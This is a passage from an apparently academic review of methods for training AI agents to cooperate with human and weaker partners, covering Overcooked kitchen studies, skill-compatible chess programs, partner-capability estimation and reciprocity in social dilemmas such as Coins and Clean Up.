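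Every agent in these experiments had learned from human data. Hu and colleagues thought it would be unfair to include agents trained without it, because such agents had scored only about 16 points with a similar clone. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to save money on participants, but it assumes that agents would rank in the same order with people as they do with the clone. The study therefore doesn't show how much training on the 235,000 games improved play with human partners.

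### Generating new partners from a few recordings

A clone blends all its demonstrators into one player. If half of them walk clockwise round a kitchen and half anticlockwise, the clone may go either way at each junction, while a real person would usually stick to one direction. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that keeps the different styles separate.

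GAMMA uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder $q$ reduces a recorded game $\tau$ to 16 numbers, $z$, which represent a player's style. The decoder $p$ predicts each of the player's actions from $z$ and the game so far. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

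The first term is the cloning objective with the style as an extra input. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so a style $z$ drawn at random from that distribution should also produce a plausible player. The programmer can then draw a new $z$ for every training game, so that the learner practises with partners who may not match anyone in the data.

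The recordings can come from people, simulated agents or both. If there are only a few human games, Liang and colleagues first train the model on a large simulated population, then fine-tune it on the human games. They then calculate the human players' average style $\bar z$ and draw practice partners from a normal distribution around it.

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, who played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent in random order. The two kitchens were Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, in which the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The human data for Counter Circuit were Carroll and colleagues' 15 games. For Multi-strategy Counter, Liang and colleagues recorded 38 games, each about a third as long. The table gives average scores with human partners for seven of the nine kinds of agent.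 In the "maximum-entropy" population, simulated agents earn a bonus for behaving differently from one another.

| Practice partners | Human games | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | none | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA model of that population | none | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Maximum-entropy population | none | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA model of that population | none | 81.1 | 88.3 |
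| Clone | 15 or 38 | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA model of the human games | 15 or 38 | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA model of the maximum-entropy population, adapted to the human games | 15 or 38 | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The best response to a clone easily beat Fictitious Co-Play in both of Liang and colleagues' kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. Liang and colleagues' population had only eight agents, in three versions each, while Strouse and colleagues' had 32. This probably explains only part of the reversal, since a population of eight did nearly as well as one of 32 in Strouse and colleagues' tests with a proxy. The studies also used different networks, learning algorithms and kitchens. A claim that human data are better or worse than simulated variety therefore means little without details of how each was used.

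The fourth and last rows of the table show what the small human dataset added. Both agents practised with partners generated from the same simulated population. Adapting those partners to human play raised the score per game by 10 points (half a soup) in Counter Circuit and 5 points (a quarter of a soup) in Multi-strategy Counter. The standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so the gain in Counter Circuit is probably real, but the one in Multi-strategy Counter may not be. The human games were much less useful on their own. The GAMMA model trained only on them produced a slightly better agent than the clone in Counter Circuit and a slightly worse one in Multi-strategy Counter.

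The adapted agent's leads over the most competitive earlier methods are 60% and 43% in the paper's text, but 20% and 9% when calculated from the scores in its table. Its lead over the best response to a clone in Multi-strategy Counter is not significant ($p = 0.43$). Some of the standard errors are also too small to be possible if each of the 80 people played each agent once and scores came in steps of 20, so the significance tests may have treated repeated measurements of the same person as independent.

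Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also hurt performance. In an earlier round of tests with people, which they label outdated, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole GAMMA model or only its decoder on the human games. Fine-tuning the whole model led to a score of 91.8 in Counter Circuit but only 34.1 in Multi-strategy Counter, where fine-tuning only the decoder led to 103.8. They suspected that the whole model had overfitted to a handful of games. In later training, a stronger penalty for deviating from the original model largely solved the problem.

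GAMMA draws its practice partners at random, so a learner may spend much of its time with partners it already handles well. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random draw with a search for difficult partners. Its method, GOAT, looks for values of $z$ that produce partners with whom the learner falls furthest short of what it could achieve, and trains the learner with those partners. GOAT keeps the generative model fixed during the search, so every partner it finds comes from a model of players who were trying to cooperate. An unrestricted search would soon find saboteurs, who are difficult partners but teach nothing about cooperation. In tests with people in Overcooked, GOAT outperformed earlier methods.

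### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Variety can also come from the task. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained an agent by plain self-play, with no other partners and no human data, but put it in a new kitchen for every game. Their generator can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. If $J_m$ is the expected score in kitchen $m$, the agent maximises

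$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[J_m(\pi, \pi)\big]$$

Jha and colleagues argue that training in a new kitchen every time should help an agent work with new partners because the agent can't rely on a fixed sequence of moves. They argue that an agent trained in one kitchen learns such a sequence, for example walking to the third square from the left and pressing a button, which fails when the partner is standing on that square. An agent that sees a new kitchen every time has to learn what the task requires, including how to get past whoever is in the way.

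Jha and colleagues tested this with 80 people from Prolific, half in the Counter Circuit kitchen and half in the Coordination Ring kitchen, in games of 200 timesteps. Their agent had never trained in either kitchen, while its main competitors had trained in the kitchen used for the test. It still scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play ($p < 0.001$), but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes some of the practice partner's moves random and teaches the agent to predict what its partner will do.

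Participants, however, rated the agent trained in many kitchens above all the competitors across seven questions on topics including enjoyment, frustration and adaptability. They rated a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T ($p < 0.01$). The original version also had the fewest collisions with people. Jha and colleagues suggest that it makes way for its partner even when the partner is doing something inefficient, which people appreciate but which slows down soup-making.

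Kitchen variety doesn't remove every convention, though. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained several such agents and compared them in the same Counter Circuit position, holding an onion beside a pot. Some tended to walk left, while others turned to the pot. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined both kinds of variety. They trained six agents by self-play across many kitchens, kept an early, a middle and a late version of each, and trained a new agent with these 18 partners $\pi_k$, again across many kitchens:

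$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{m,\,k}\big[J_m(\pi, \pi_k)\big]$$

The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it can do accurately only by anticipating its partner's move. Without this extra task, it did clearly worse with independently trained partners.

Seventy-three people from Prolific played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The new agent had the highest average score and scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, the maximum-entropy method, Jha and colleagues' method and two others. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

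Some of what the agent had learned about simulated partners also applied to people. It predicted the participants' next movements better than chance, although it had never seen a person play. Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify a simulated partner as an early, middle or late version from the agent's internal state. In games with people, the participants it classed as late versions reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The match was loose, but it suggests that the agent had learned something general about how competent cooks play.

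In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 40 participants each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of the five standard kitchens. Kang and colleagues' own agent practises with partners that lose points for coming near certain states, such as a spot on the usual route, and so learn a different way to make soup. It scored highest in every kitchen, had the fewest collisions per soup and received the best ratings for coordination. However, Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each kitchen, which may explain part of its lead.

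These three studies show that people can work well with agents trained without human play. None of them tested a best response to a clone, so they can't show whether such an agent would have done better or worse. Combining the two approaches might work better than either alone. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that a few human games are most useful when added to a large simulated population, but none of these studies added human games to the training of an agent that learned across many kitchens.

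### Warmth, competence and the choice of a partner

In the soup game, an agent has no selfish option, so people can judge only how well it coordinates. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) instead used a social dilemma game called Coins. Two players of different colours walk around a room and pick up coins in both colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin they take, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The pair scores highest if both players take only coins of their own colour.

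The agents learned by reinforcement learning in self-play, without demonstrators. Two were selfish and were rewarded only for their own points. The other two were prosocial and received an extra incentive to achieve a particular balance between their own reward and their partner's. McKee and colleagues express this balance as an angle, with 0° for a selfish agent and 45° for one that aims for equal rewards. The selfish agents took every coin they could reach, and their joint score stayed around zero because each wrongly taken coin lowered it by a point. The prosocial agents learned to avoid their partner's coins. McKee and colleagues also made one agent of each type clumsy by replacing half of its chosen actions.

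In the first of three studies, 101 people played 12 one-minute games, three with each agent, and earned 10 cents per point. After every game they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner was. They rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones and the steady agents as more competent than the clumsy ones (both $p < 0.001$). They preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Among the selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, presumably because it was worse at taking their coins.

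The second study, with 99 people, repeated the first with 2 points added to every reward, so that nobody could lose points. The third used these new rewards and replaced the question about preferences with a real choice. Each of 301 people played one game with one agent and then decided whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Participants' impressions of warmth and competence predicted this choice better than their scores did, as they had for stated preferences. This choice is closer to real life than a rating, because people can usually stop using a system they don't like.

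These studies show that an agent can seem considerate to strangers without imitating anyone, as long as its reward takes their interests into account. None of the agents learned from human play, so the studies don't show whether imitation would have worked as well. Being considerate in Coins is also easy, since the agent only has to leave some coins where they are. The result therefore provides little evidence about coordination in games like Overcooked.

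### What people reveal that proxies don't

In Strouse and colleagues' study, the agents ranked in the same broad order with a human proxy as with people, with Fictitious Co-Play first, the best response to a clone second and self-play third. Proxies were less reliable in Liang and colleagues' study. With a held-out proxy, the agent adapted to human games had no great advantage over the best response to a clone, but with people in Counter Circuit it scored 91 points and the best response scored 54. Choosing between these agents with the proxy alone could easily have led to the wrong choice. Liang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the best response learning to exploit exactly the kind of player that the proxy is.

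Unlike a fixed proxy, human partners can learn. About half of Liang and colleagues' participants described themselves as new to Overcooked, and scores rose as they played more games. People also learn a particular partner's habits. The experts in Hu and colleagues' repeated games scored about three to four points more with each agent than the experts who played with it only once, although the two groups also differed in pay and in whether they knew which agent they were playing with. Because this adaptation can hide an agent's weaknesses, researchers have proposed measures of interdependence, or how much the players rely on each other.

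People presumably also get tired or bored, especially in a study like Kang and colleagues', where they play 35 games in a row, whereas a proxy plays the same way throughout. These studies vary the order of the agents so that fatigue doesn't favour any one of them, but they don't measure fatigue separately from practice. We therefore don't know whether people who can tolerate an agent for a minute could still tolerate it after an afternoon.

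The clearest advantage of human participants is that they have opinions about their partners, which often diverge from the score. E3T earned more points than Jha and colleagues' agent but got worse ratings. In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent trained with Liang and colleagues' GAMMA model of human games scored lower than the one trained with the clone, but people rated it more favourably. Participants' comments give some idea of why ratings and scores differ. One of Strouse and colleagues' participants, who was slower than the agents, liked partners that would take tomatoes and plates from them instead of working independently. Others complained of agents that stood still until the participant moved out of the way. An agent can deliver many soups while completely ignoring its partner, and the score would not show how annoying the partner found it.

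The human evidence is narrow, however. The Overcooked games lasted a minute or 200 timesteps, and three of the five studies used only two kitchens, with Counter Circuit in all of them. Most participants came from Prolific. Strouse and colleagues accepted only people in the United States with at least 20 approved studies and a 95% approval rate. Such people are probably more attentive and more used to following instructions than the average user of a finished product. Hu and colleagues found it hard to recruit enough players "with good intent" for their Hanabi games. Nearly all these participants wanted the team to succeed, and many were paid for each soup or point, so their scores don't measure how well the agents work with partners who have other goals.

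## Partners with less skill than the demonstrators

A partner who wants to cooperate can still play poorly with someone much less skilled. In Hu, Wu and colleagues' Hanabi games, beginners scored lower with human experts than with either agent, though the experts presumably wanted to win. An agent that learns only from capable players could have the same problem.

A clone can fail by waiting for a contribution that never comes. Suppose the demonstrators' partners always filled the pot promptly, so a demonstrator with a plate only had to stand beside the pot. A clone will stand there too, and if its partner never brings the onions, it will keep waiting, because nothing in the kitchen changes and waiting was the right action in every similar recording.

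An agent can also set up positions that its partner cannot use. Suppose that after a daring chess move, a strong player who takes over would win 80% of the time and a weak player 40%. After a quiet move, the strong player would win 65% of the time and the weak player 60%. The daring move is better if the strong player takes over. If a coin toss decides who takes over, the daring move wins 60% of the time and the quiet one 62.5%.

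### Three chefs as a test

The cooking scenarios in Melting Pot can show whether an agent waits for help. Agapiou and colleagues pair the agent with a skilled, semi-skilled or unhelpful chef. The skilled chef works very effectively if the agent does its share. The semi-skilled chef comes from an earlier point in the same training, much like the half-trained partners in Fictitious Co-Play. The unhelpful chef never moves. In Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with the unhelpful chef can still make soup alone, though less efficiently. In Cramped Room, the agent has to work alone and without the supplies that the chef is blocking. Forced Coordination has no unhelpful chef because neither player there can finish a soup alone.

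The three scores are most informative when compared, because only an agent that adapts should do well with all three partners. An agent that relies on its partner should do well with the skilled chef but earn nothing with the unhelpful one, while an agent that ignores its partner should cope with the unhelpful chef but gain little from the skilled one.

The published baseline scores can't be interpreted this way, because the agents had barely learned to cook. An agent that moved at random outscored every trained agent when paired with the skilled chef, because it stayed out of the way while they interfered. In four kitchens, even agents that had trained with the unhelpful chef did no better than random. Agapiou and colleagues explain that they left out the intermediate rewards most earlier research used in training, and that soup-making is very hard to discover without them. The design would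 be more useful with agents that can already cook.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) propose borrowing the idea of unit tests from software engineering. Designers look for unusual things a partner might do and write a separate test for each, because an average score can hide a failure in a rare situation.

### Strength and compatibility in chess

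Chess programs are available at almost any level, so they can be used to separate skill from compatibility. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) puts a strong program, the senior, and a weak one, the junior, on the same team. The standard senior is a small version of Leela, an open-source version of the self-taught program AlphaZero, and it still plays at a superhuman level. The junior is Maia 1100, which imitates human players at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

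The teams play two variants of chess. In tag team, a coin toss before every move decides whether the senior or the junior makes it, and they can't consult each other. In hand and brain, the senior names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chooses a move with a piece of that type. A senior that finds an excellent knight move must account for which knight move the junior will make.

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of senior for these games:

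- Tree is Maia with a search added. Maia normally picks a move without looking ahead. Tree explores possible continuations, but it uses Maia's own predictions and evaluations to do so, and therefore expects the kind of moves that its junior would make.
- Expector has a model of every other player in the game. In tag team it considers the four equally likely answers to who will make the next two moves, one by the opposing team and one by its own.
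- Attuned starts as a copy of Leela and trains further on games between two teams of Leela and Maia, 8,000 of them for training and 2,000 for checking the result.

If $w(m, s)$ is the expected chance of winning after move $m$ when the sequence of players is $s$, with 1 for a senior and 0 for a junior, Expector picks

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s \in \{00,\,01,\,10,\,11\}} w(m, s)$$

In hand and brain it instead averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.

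Every team played at least 1,000 games against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives win shares, which count a draw as half a win, so 50% means the new senior was as useful to its junior as Leela. The last column is for ordinary chess, without juniors. Attuned has two entries there because Hamade and colleagues trained a separate version for each variant.

| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
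|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% and 4.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three seniors are better partners for Maia than Leela is, but they lose badly to Leela when they play alone. Tree almost never beats Leela, yet it is the best of the three at hand and brain. Being weak or similar to the junior isn't enough to make a good senior, because a second copy of Maia is terrible in that role. Compatibility is therefore separate from strength, though a good senior needs some of both.

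### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

The win shares overstate how much these seniors help their partners, because a senior can also win by exploiting the opposing team's weak junior. Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, Expector's moves lowered it by an average of 1.37 percentage points and Leela's by 1.16, so Expector itself played slightly worse. But Expector's junior lowered it by only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior. Part of this difference arose because Expector left its own junior easier positions, and part because it set traps for Leela's junior.

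To separate the two effects, the researchers built one version of Expector that only tried to trick the opposing junior and another that only tried to help its own. The first won 62.5% of its games against Leela and the second won 57.0%. Helping was enough to beat Leela, but tricking the opposing junior raised the win rate more, and a purely cooperative task like Overcooked has no opponent to trick.

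Attuned showed no immediate helping effect. It won partly by setting traps and partly because its earlier moves led to positions in which its own junior later played better. In hand and brain, Tree's choice of piece made its junior's moves slightly worse on average than those Maia would have chosen unaided, but Tree appears to have made up for this by causing the other side to make larger errors.

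### When the junior changes

Each senior in the table played with the junior it was designed for. Hamade and colleagues also built seniors for Maia 1900, a clone of players at about the 83rd percentile, and then tested each senior with the other junior. The three kinds of senior and the two variants give six comparisons in each direction. Seniors built for the stronger junior beat Leela in all six when they played with the weaker one, with win shares of 51% to 57%. Seniors built for the weaker junior beat Leela in only three of six when they played with the stronger one, and one had a win share of just 37.5%. Hamade and colleagues suspect that these seniors made bad moves to set traps that the stronger opposing junior didn't fall for.

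They next used models of 23 individual players as juniors in tag team. Expector's only model of each player was the generic Maia with the nearest rating. Its median win share was 53.3%, and it had a significant lead over Leela for 18 of the 23. Skill was not the only thing that mattered, because a program and a person with the same rating make different mistakes. When the junior was Stockfish, a conventional chess program, weakened to about the level of Maia 1100, the seniors built for Maia won only 44%.

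All of this evidence comes from programs. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) examines when people switch roles while playing hand and brain with an AI, so it doesn't show whether people would benefit from a compatible senior.

### Partners who are slow at one job

Hamade and colleagues gave Expector a model of its weaker partner, but an agent in a kitchen with a stranger has to find out for itself what the stranger is good at. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, asked whether agents can learn to do this through ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

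Soup-making consisted of two jobs, putting ingredients in the pot and serving. Partners differed only in how many timesteps they had to wait between actions at each job. These delays were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in the tests, so the fastest and slowest test partners were new to the agent. The agent always had a delay of 2. It could assign the partner to either job at any time, and the partner always obeyed.

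The agent's network had a memory but no special component for modelling others, and its only goal was to make soup. Across five kitchens, it scored higher with the test partners than both an agent without memory and an agent trained with a single partner. It also tended to give its partners the job they were faster at. When Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced a partner halfway through a game with one with the opposite strengths, soup production dropped and then recovered as the agent reassigned the jobs.

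To see what the agent had learned about its partners, the researchers trained simple classifiers to infer a partner's delays from the agent's memory. The classifiers performed at chance at the start of a game and improved as it went on. They did much worse for an agent that had trained with the same range of partners but could not assign jobs. That agent's memory held some information about its partners, but less than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. Experience with weak partners therefore isn't enough to make an agent learn about them; the agent also needs a decision for which the information is useful.

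However, an agent does not necessarily use the information in its memory. The agent trained with a single partner had more of this information than the agent that could not assign jobs, but it still allocated work less well than the agent trained with many partners.

The agent's own speed also mattered. With a delay shorter than 2, it tended to settle on a routine that didn't depend on the partner, presumably because it could do most of the work itself. This suggests that very capable agents may not learn what a weak partner can do, because they have the least need to. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *NestRL* that agents trained with diverse partners may end up ignoring the partner entirely. Such an agent could score well even if a human partner had nothing to do.

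### Carrying an estimate from one task to the next

Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent starts each game with no information about its partner. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, want a household robot to carry over what it has learned about a person from one chore to the next. They represent the person as a list of abilities, each either present or absent, such as picking things up in the kitchen.

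After each task, the robot generates 500 possible lists. For each one, a planning program works out how a team with those abilities would have done the task, and the robot keeps the list if the plan resembles what actually happened. If $Q$ is the collection of lists kept so far, over all tasks, the estimated probability of ability $i$ is

$$\theta_i = \frac{\text{number of lists in } Q \text{ that include ability } i}{\text{number of lists in } Q}$$

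For example, if only 6 of the 40 lists the robot has kept include carrying plates to the bedroom, the probability is 0.15. Because this is below one half, the robot treats the ability as missing and plans to carry the plates itself.

In a simulated flat, the estimates of 20 abilities were almost perfect after five tasks. The simulated person could correct the robot whenever its action conflicted with the person's plan. Corrections fell from about 75% of actions to below 5% with a person who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, and to below 30% with a more capable one. The less capable person may have been easier for the robot to work with because there were fewer sensible plans to choose from.

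The method helped less in a version of Overcooked with 10 abilities. The agent assigned its partner far fewer impossible actions than an agent that assumed its partner could do everything, but for two of the three types of partner the number of corrections hardly changed. An agent can learn what its partner is able to do, such as whether it can chop vegetables, without learning which of several good plans the partner has in mind.

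The abilities of real people were harder to estimate. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 people playing 225 games with some actions disabled. The original method was wrong about 49%, 75% and 46% of the abilities for the three types of restriction, because people rarely followed the single plan that the program predicted. A version that compares each game with up to 50 plans reduced the errors to 29%, 39% and 27%. But two of the restrictions removed three abilities out of ten, so assuming that people could do everything would have been wrong about only 30% of the abilities in those cases. The researchers worked from recordings, so they didn't test whether the estimates would have made the agent a better partner.

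### Partners who know fewer conventions

A partner may be quick and accurate but know only some of the ways to coordinate. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compares this to two people who speak several languages and have to find the best one they share. An agent that always adopts its partner's first choice may settle on a way to coordinate that both are bad at.

Their method trains agents in three stages. The first agents each follow one fixed convention. The next are followers, which learn to adapt to a limited set of these conventions, and the method caps how good the best convention in that set can be. The final agent trains with all of these agents. It learns to propose a valuable convention, see whether the partner goes along with it, and switch to a less valuable one if the partner doesn't.

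Any agent will score less with a limited partner than with a versatile one, so Sriraman and colleagues measure efficiency, the share of the best possible score with that particular partner:

$$\eta(\pi, \pi') = \frac{J(\pi, \pi')}{\max_{\hat\pi} J(\hat\pi, \pi')}$$

The same correction would be useful for comparing scores with the three chefs.

In one test game, two players must meet at one of four landmarks. When some landmarks were worth more than others, the new agent reached 89% efficiency with unfamiliar followers, compared with 79% for a best response to the fixed conventions alone. In a matrix game, where players repeatedly try to choose matching actions with different payoffs, the figures were 75% and 65%. The advantage largely disappeared when all conventions were worth the same, since there was then no better convention to propose.

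When paired with a copy of itself, however, the new agent had the lowest efficiency of four methods (60%) in the matrix game with unequal payoffs. The method that did worst with unfamiliar followers reached 92% with its own copy. Ranking these two agents by self-play would therefore have reversed their order with unfamiliar followers.

Sriraman and colleagues also trained an agent with fixed-convention partners that sometimes acted at random. This agent did no better with limited followers than the plain best response, so practice with erratic partners doesn't necessarily prepare an agent for partners with a small repertoire. The test partners in all these experiments were programs, and each result is an average over only three training runs.

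Waiting can be sensible if the partner adapts. Biswas and colleagues trained agents for a kitchen where two cooks must settle on one of three salads without talking, and each has to supply one of the ingredients. The agents learned both to wait and to take the initiative while practising with partners that had learned to adapt. In a study with 25 people, they succeeded more often than agents trained with earlier methods. An agent that has learned to wait still needs a way to notice when its partner isn't going to act.

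### Weak partners in training and estimates during play

These experiments suggest either adding weak partners to training or estimating a partner's ability during play. Adding weak partners is simple, but the designer has to guess what kind of weakness the agent will meet. In chess, practice with Maia didn't help when the partner was an equally weak version of Stockfish.

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, try to avoid this guesswork by basing their simulated partners' weaknesses on measurements of people. In their game, one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters, so neither can land it alone. The simulated partners take 140 to 190 milliseconds to react and another 120 to 150 to recover, and they miss small changes in speed and tilt. Within those limits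 they play as well as they can, whereas half-trained agents are weak because they have not yet learned the task. Agents trained this way matched the best alternatives when paired with unfamiliar simulated partners, and they were the only agents whose scores did not depend on how their training partners had been generated. Simmons and colleagues have designed a study with people but do not yet report its results.

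The chess results suggest that estimating ability during play could help more. When the junior was a model of one particular player, Expector won 57% when it had only a generic Maia and 68% when it had that player's own model. For another player, the figures were 53% and 66.5%. But Expector received these models in advance, and Tisnikar and colleagues' results with people show how hard it is to infer one from a few games. Estimating ability also takes time, which matters in a one-minute test but much less for a robot that works with the same person every day.

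One remedy can also support another. Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent could estimate its partners' speed during play because it had trained with many partners of different speeds. Tisnikar and colleagues' method needs no practice partners, but it needs a planner that can simulate the whole task for every list of abilities.

None of these studies compares either remedy with plain imitation of strong cooperators. Two side results from Hamade and colleagues come closest. One concerns Tree, whose knowledge of chess comes entirely from human games. With Maia 1100 as its junior, the version built from the games of stronger players won 51% in tag team and 57% in hand and brain, while the version built from the games of weak players won 56.5% and 60%. Learning from capable players carried over to a weaker partner, but learning from players like the partner worked better. However, the demonstrators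 had been playing ordinary chess, so this result concerns imitation of skill rather than cooperation.

The other is a version of Attuned that learned to predict only Leela's moves in the mixed-team games, not Maia's. Its win share rose from 12.5% to 36.5% when it played alone against Leela, but fell from 55% to 52% in tag team, below all eight training runs of the standard version (53.5% to 56%). Leaving out the weak player's moves is similar to removing low contributors from a set of demonstrations, and here it improved the program's own play but made it a worse partner. The reason may be specific to programs that search ahead. Attuned uses the same network to choose its own moves and to predict the moves that follow, so learning Maia's moves probably helped it predict what its partner would do. A clone that doesn't search ahead couldn't use Maia's moves this way and might simply copy the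 mistakes.

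## Partners who may not cooperate

In a social dilemma, a capable partner may choose not to cooperate because it earns more by letting the agent do the work. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) calls an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once there is evidence that its partner is uncooperative.

Most of the agents in this section did not learn from demonstrators. They became cooperative because their training rewarded them for what their partners or their group earned. Their encounters with defectors are therefore only indirect evidence about agents cloned from cooperative demonstrators.

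### Switching between two policies

Tit-for-tat is easy to program in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating or defecting takes a single move. In most games, each takes a long series of moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, therefore train two complete policies by self-play. Each player's reward is the sum of both players' points for the prosocial policy and only the player's own points for the selfish one.

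The agent begins each game with the prosocial policy and keeps an account of what its partner gains by departing from it. If the partner takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the agent adds

$$D = Q(s, a) - Q(s, a^C)$$

to the account. Here $a^C$ is the action that the prosocial policy would have chosen for the partner, and $Q$ is the partner's expected score if both players cooperate from then on. The agent estimates the difference by simulating both continuations. Once the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly for $k$ turns, enough to cost the partner more than it gained. It then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

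In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on theory, the partner gains 2 points by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, relative to mutual cooperation, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make defection unprofitable. Against a partner that always defects, the agent would cooperate in rounds 1, 4, 7 and 10 and earn 6 points over ten rounds, compared with 0 for an unconditional cooperator and 9 for tit-for-tat.

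Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the design in Coins, the game in which a player who takes the other's coins gains fewer points than the other loses. The table gives average points per game, calculated from their results. The last column shows how many more points a partner earns by always cooperating than by always playing selfishly.

| Agent | With its own copy | With a selfish agent | Partner's gain from cooperating |
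|---|---|---|---|
| Always prosocial | 68 | −56 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 2 | −58 |
| Switching | 63 | −14 | 33 |
| Selfish forever after one deviation | 2 | 2 | −59 |

The switching agent gave up little when paired with a copy of itself, and it lost far less to a selfish agent than the always-prosocial agent did. It was also the only agent whose partner did better by cooperating. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new selfish learners against these agents, the learners exploited the always-prosocial agent but learned to cooperate with the switching one.

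The unforgiving agent in the last row failed even with its own copy because it treats a partner's move as defection whenever its prosocial policy would not have chosen that move. The switching agent compares outcomes instead, so it doesn't punish a partner for reaching the same result in a different way. This should help with strangers who cooperate in unfamiliar ways. The design still assumes that all ways of cooperating are compatible and divide the points between the players in the same way, and it needs a simulator and knowledge of the partner's rewards.

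### Matching a partner within a game

A switching agent is either fully prosocial or fully selfish. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, wanted agents that could match any degree of cooperation. They trained two kinds together. Innovators are ordinary selfish learners. Imitators also receive the game's reward, but they pay a penalty when they are more or less "nice" than the innovator:

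$$r_{\text{int}} = -\big(N(T_{\text{im}}) - N(T_{\text{inv}})\big)^2$$

Here $T_{\text{im}}$ and $T_{\text{inv}}$ are the situations and actions of the imitator and the innovator so far, and $N$ is their niceness:

$$N(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma^{\,t-i}\,\big[Q(s_i, a_i) - V(s_i)\big]$$

$V(s_i)$ is the imitator's expected reward when the innovator is in situation $s_i$, and $Q(s_i, a_i)$ is its expected reward once the innovator has taken action $a_i$. An action is nice if it raises the other player's expected reward. The factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives older actions less weight, so the imitator gradually forgives. A neural network learns $Q$ and $V$ from the innovator's actions and the imitator's rewards, and is then also used to rate the imitator's own actions. Using the same network for both players works only if they have the same options and payoffs.

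In a simpler version, the researchers define niceness by hand. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, for example, it is the amount of waste a player has recently removed. If the innovator has removed ten pieces and an imitator four, the penalty is 36 before scaling, and it falls to 25 when the imitator removes one more.

In Clean Up, one innovator and four imitators earned far more than five selfish learners and did much more cleaning. In a typical game, the innovator went to the river from time to time and several imitators joined it. The second large test was Harvest, where apples grow back faster if other apples are nearby and a patch picked bare never grows back. Selfish groups learned to strip the orchard so quickly that the average apple was picked a tenth of the way through the game, compared with halfway for a perfectly even harvest. Groups with imitators also overharvested early in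 training but then recovered.

Both versions improved on selfish play in Coins, but neither came close to the switching agent's almost perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think the switching agent's sharper response to defection is easier for a partner to learn from.

They also tested whether ordinary copying would be enough. In Clean Up, they removed the niceness penalty and kept only the penalty for departing from the innovator's policy. The group did no better than selfish learners. A policy copied over many games does not respond to the partner's behavior during a game, so the innovator can neglect the river without any immediate consequence. An imitator that matches niceness responds to that neglect by cleaning less in the same game, so the innovator gets fewer apples.

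This finding about imitation is narrow. The copied player was a selfish learner, so the experiment does not show that clones of cooperative people would fail. The partners were also not strangers, since they had all trained together. The innovator had learned to cooperate with partners who reciprocated. When the researchers put copies of it together without imitators and let them continue learning, cleaning soon declined.

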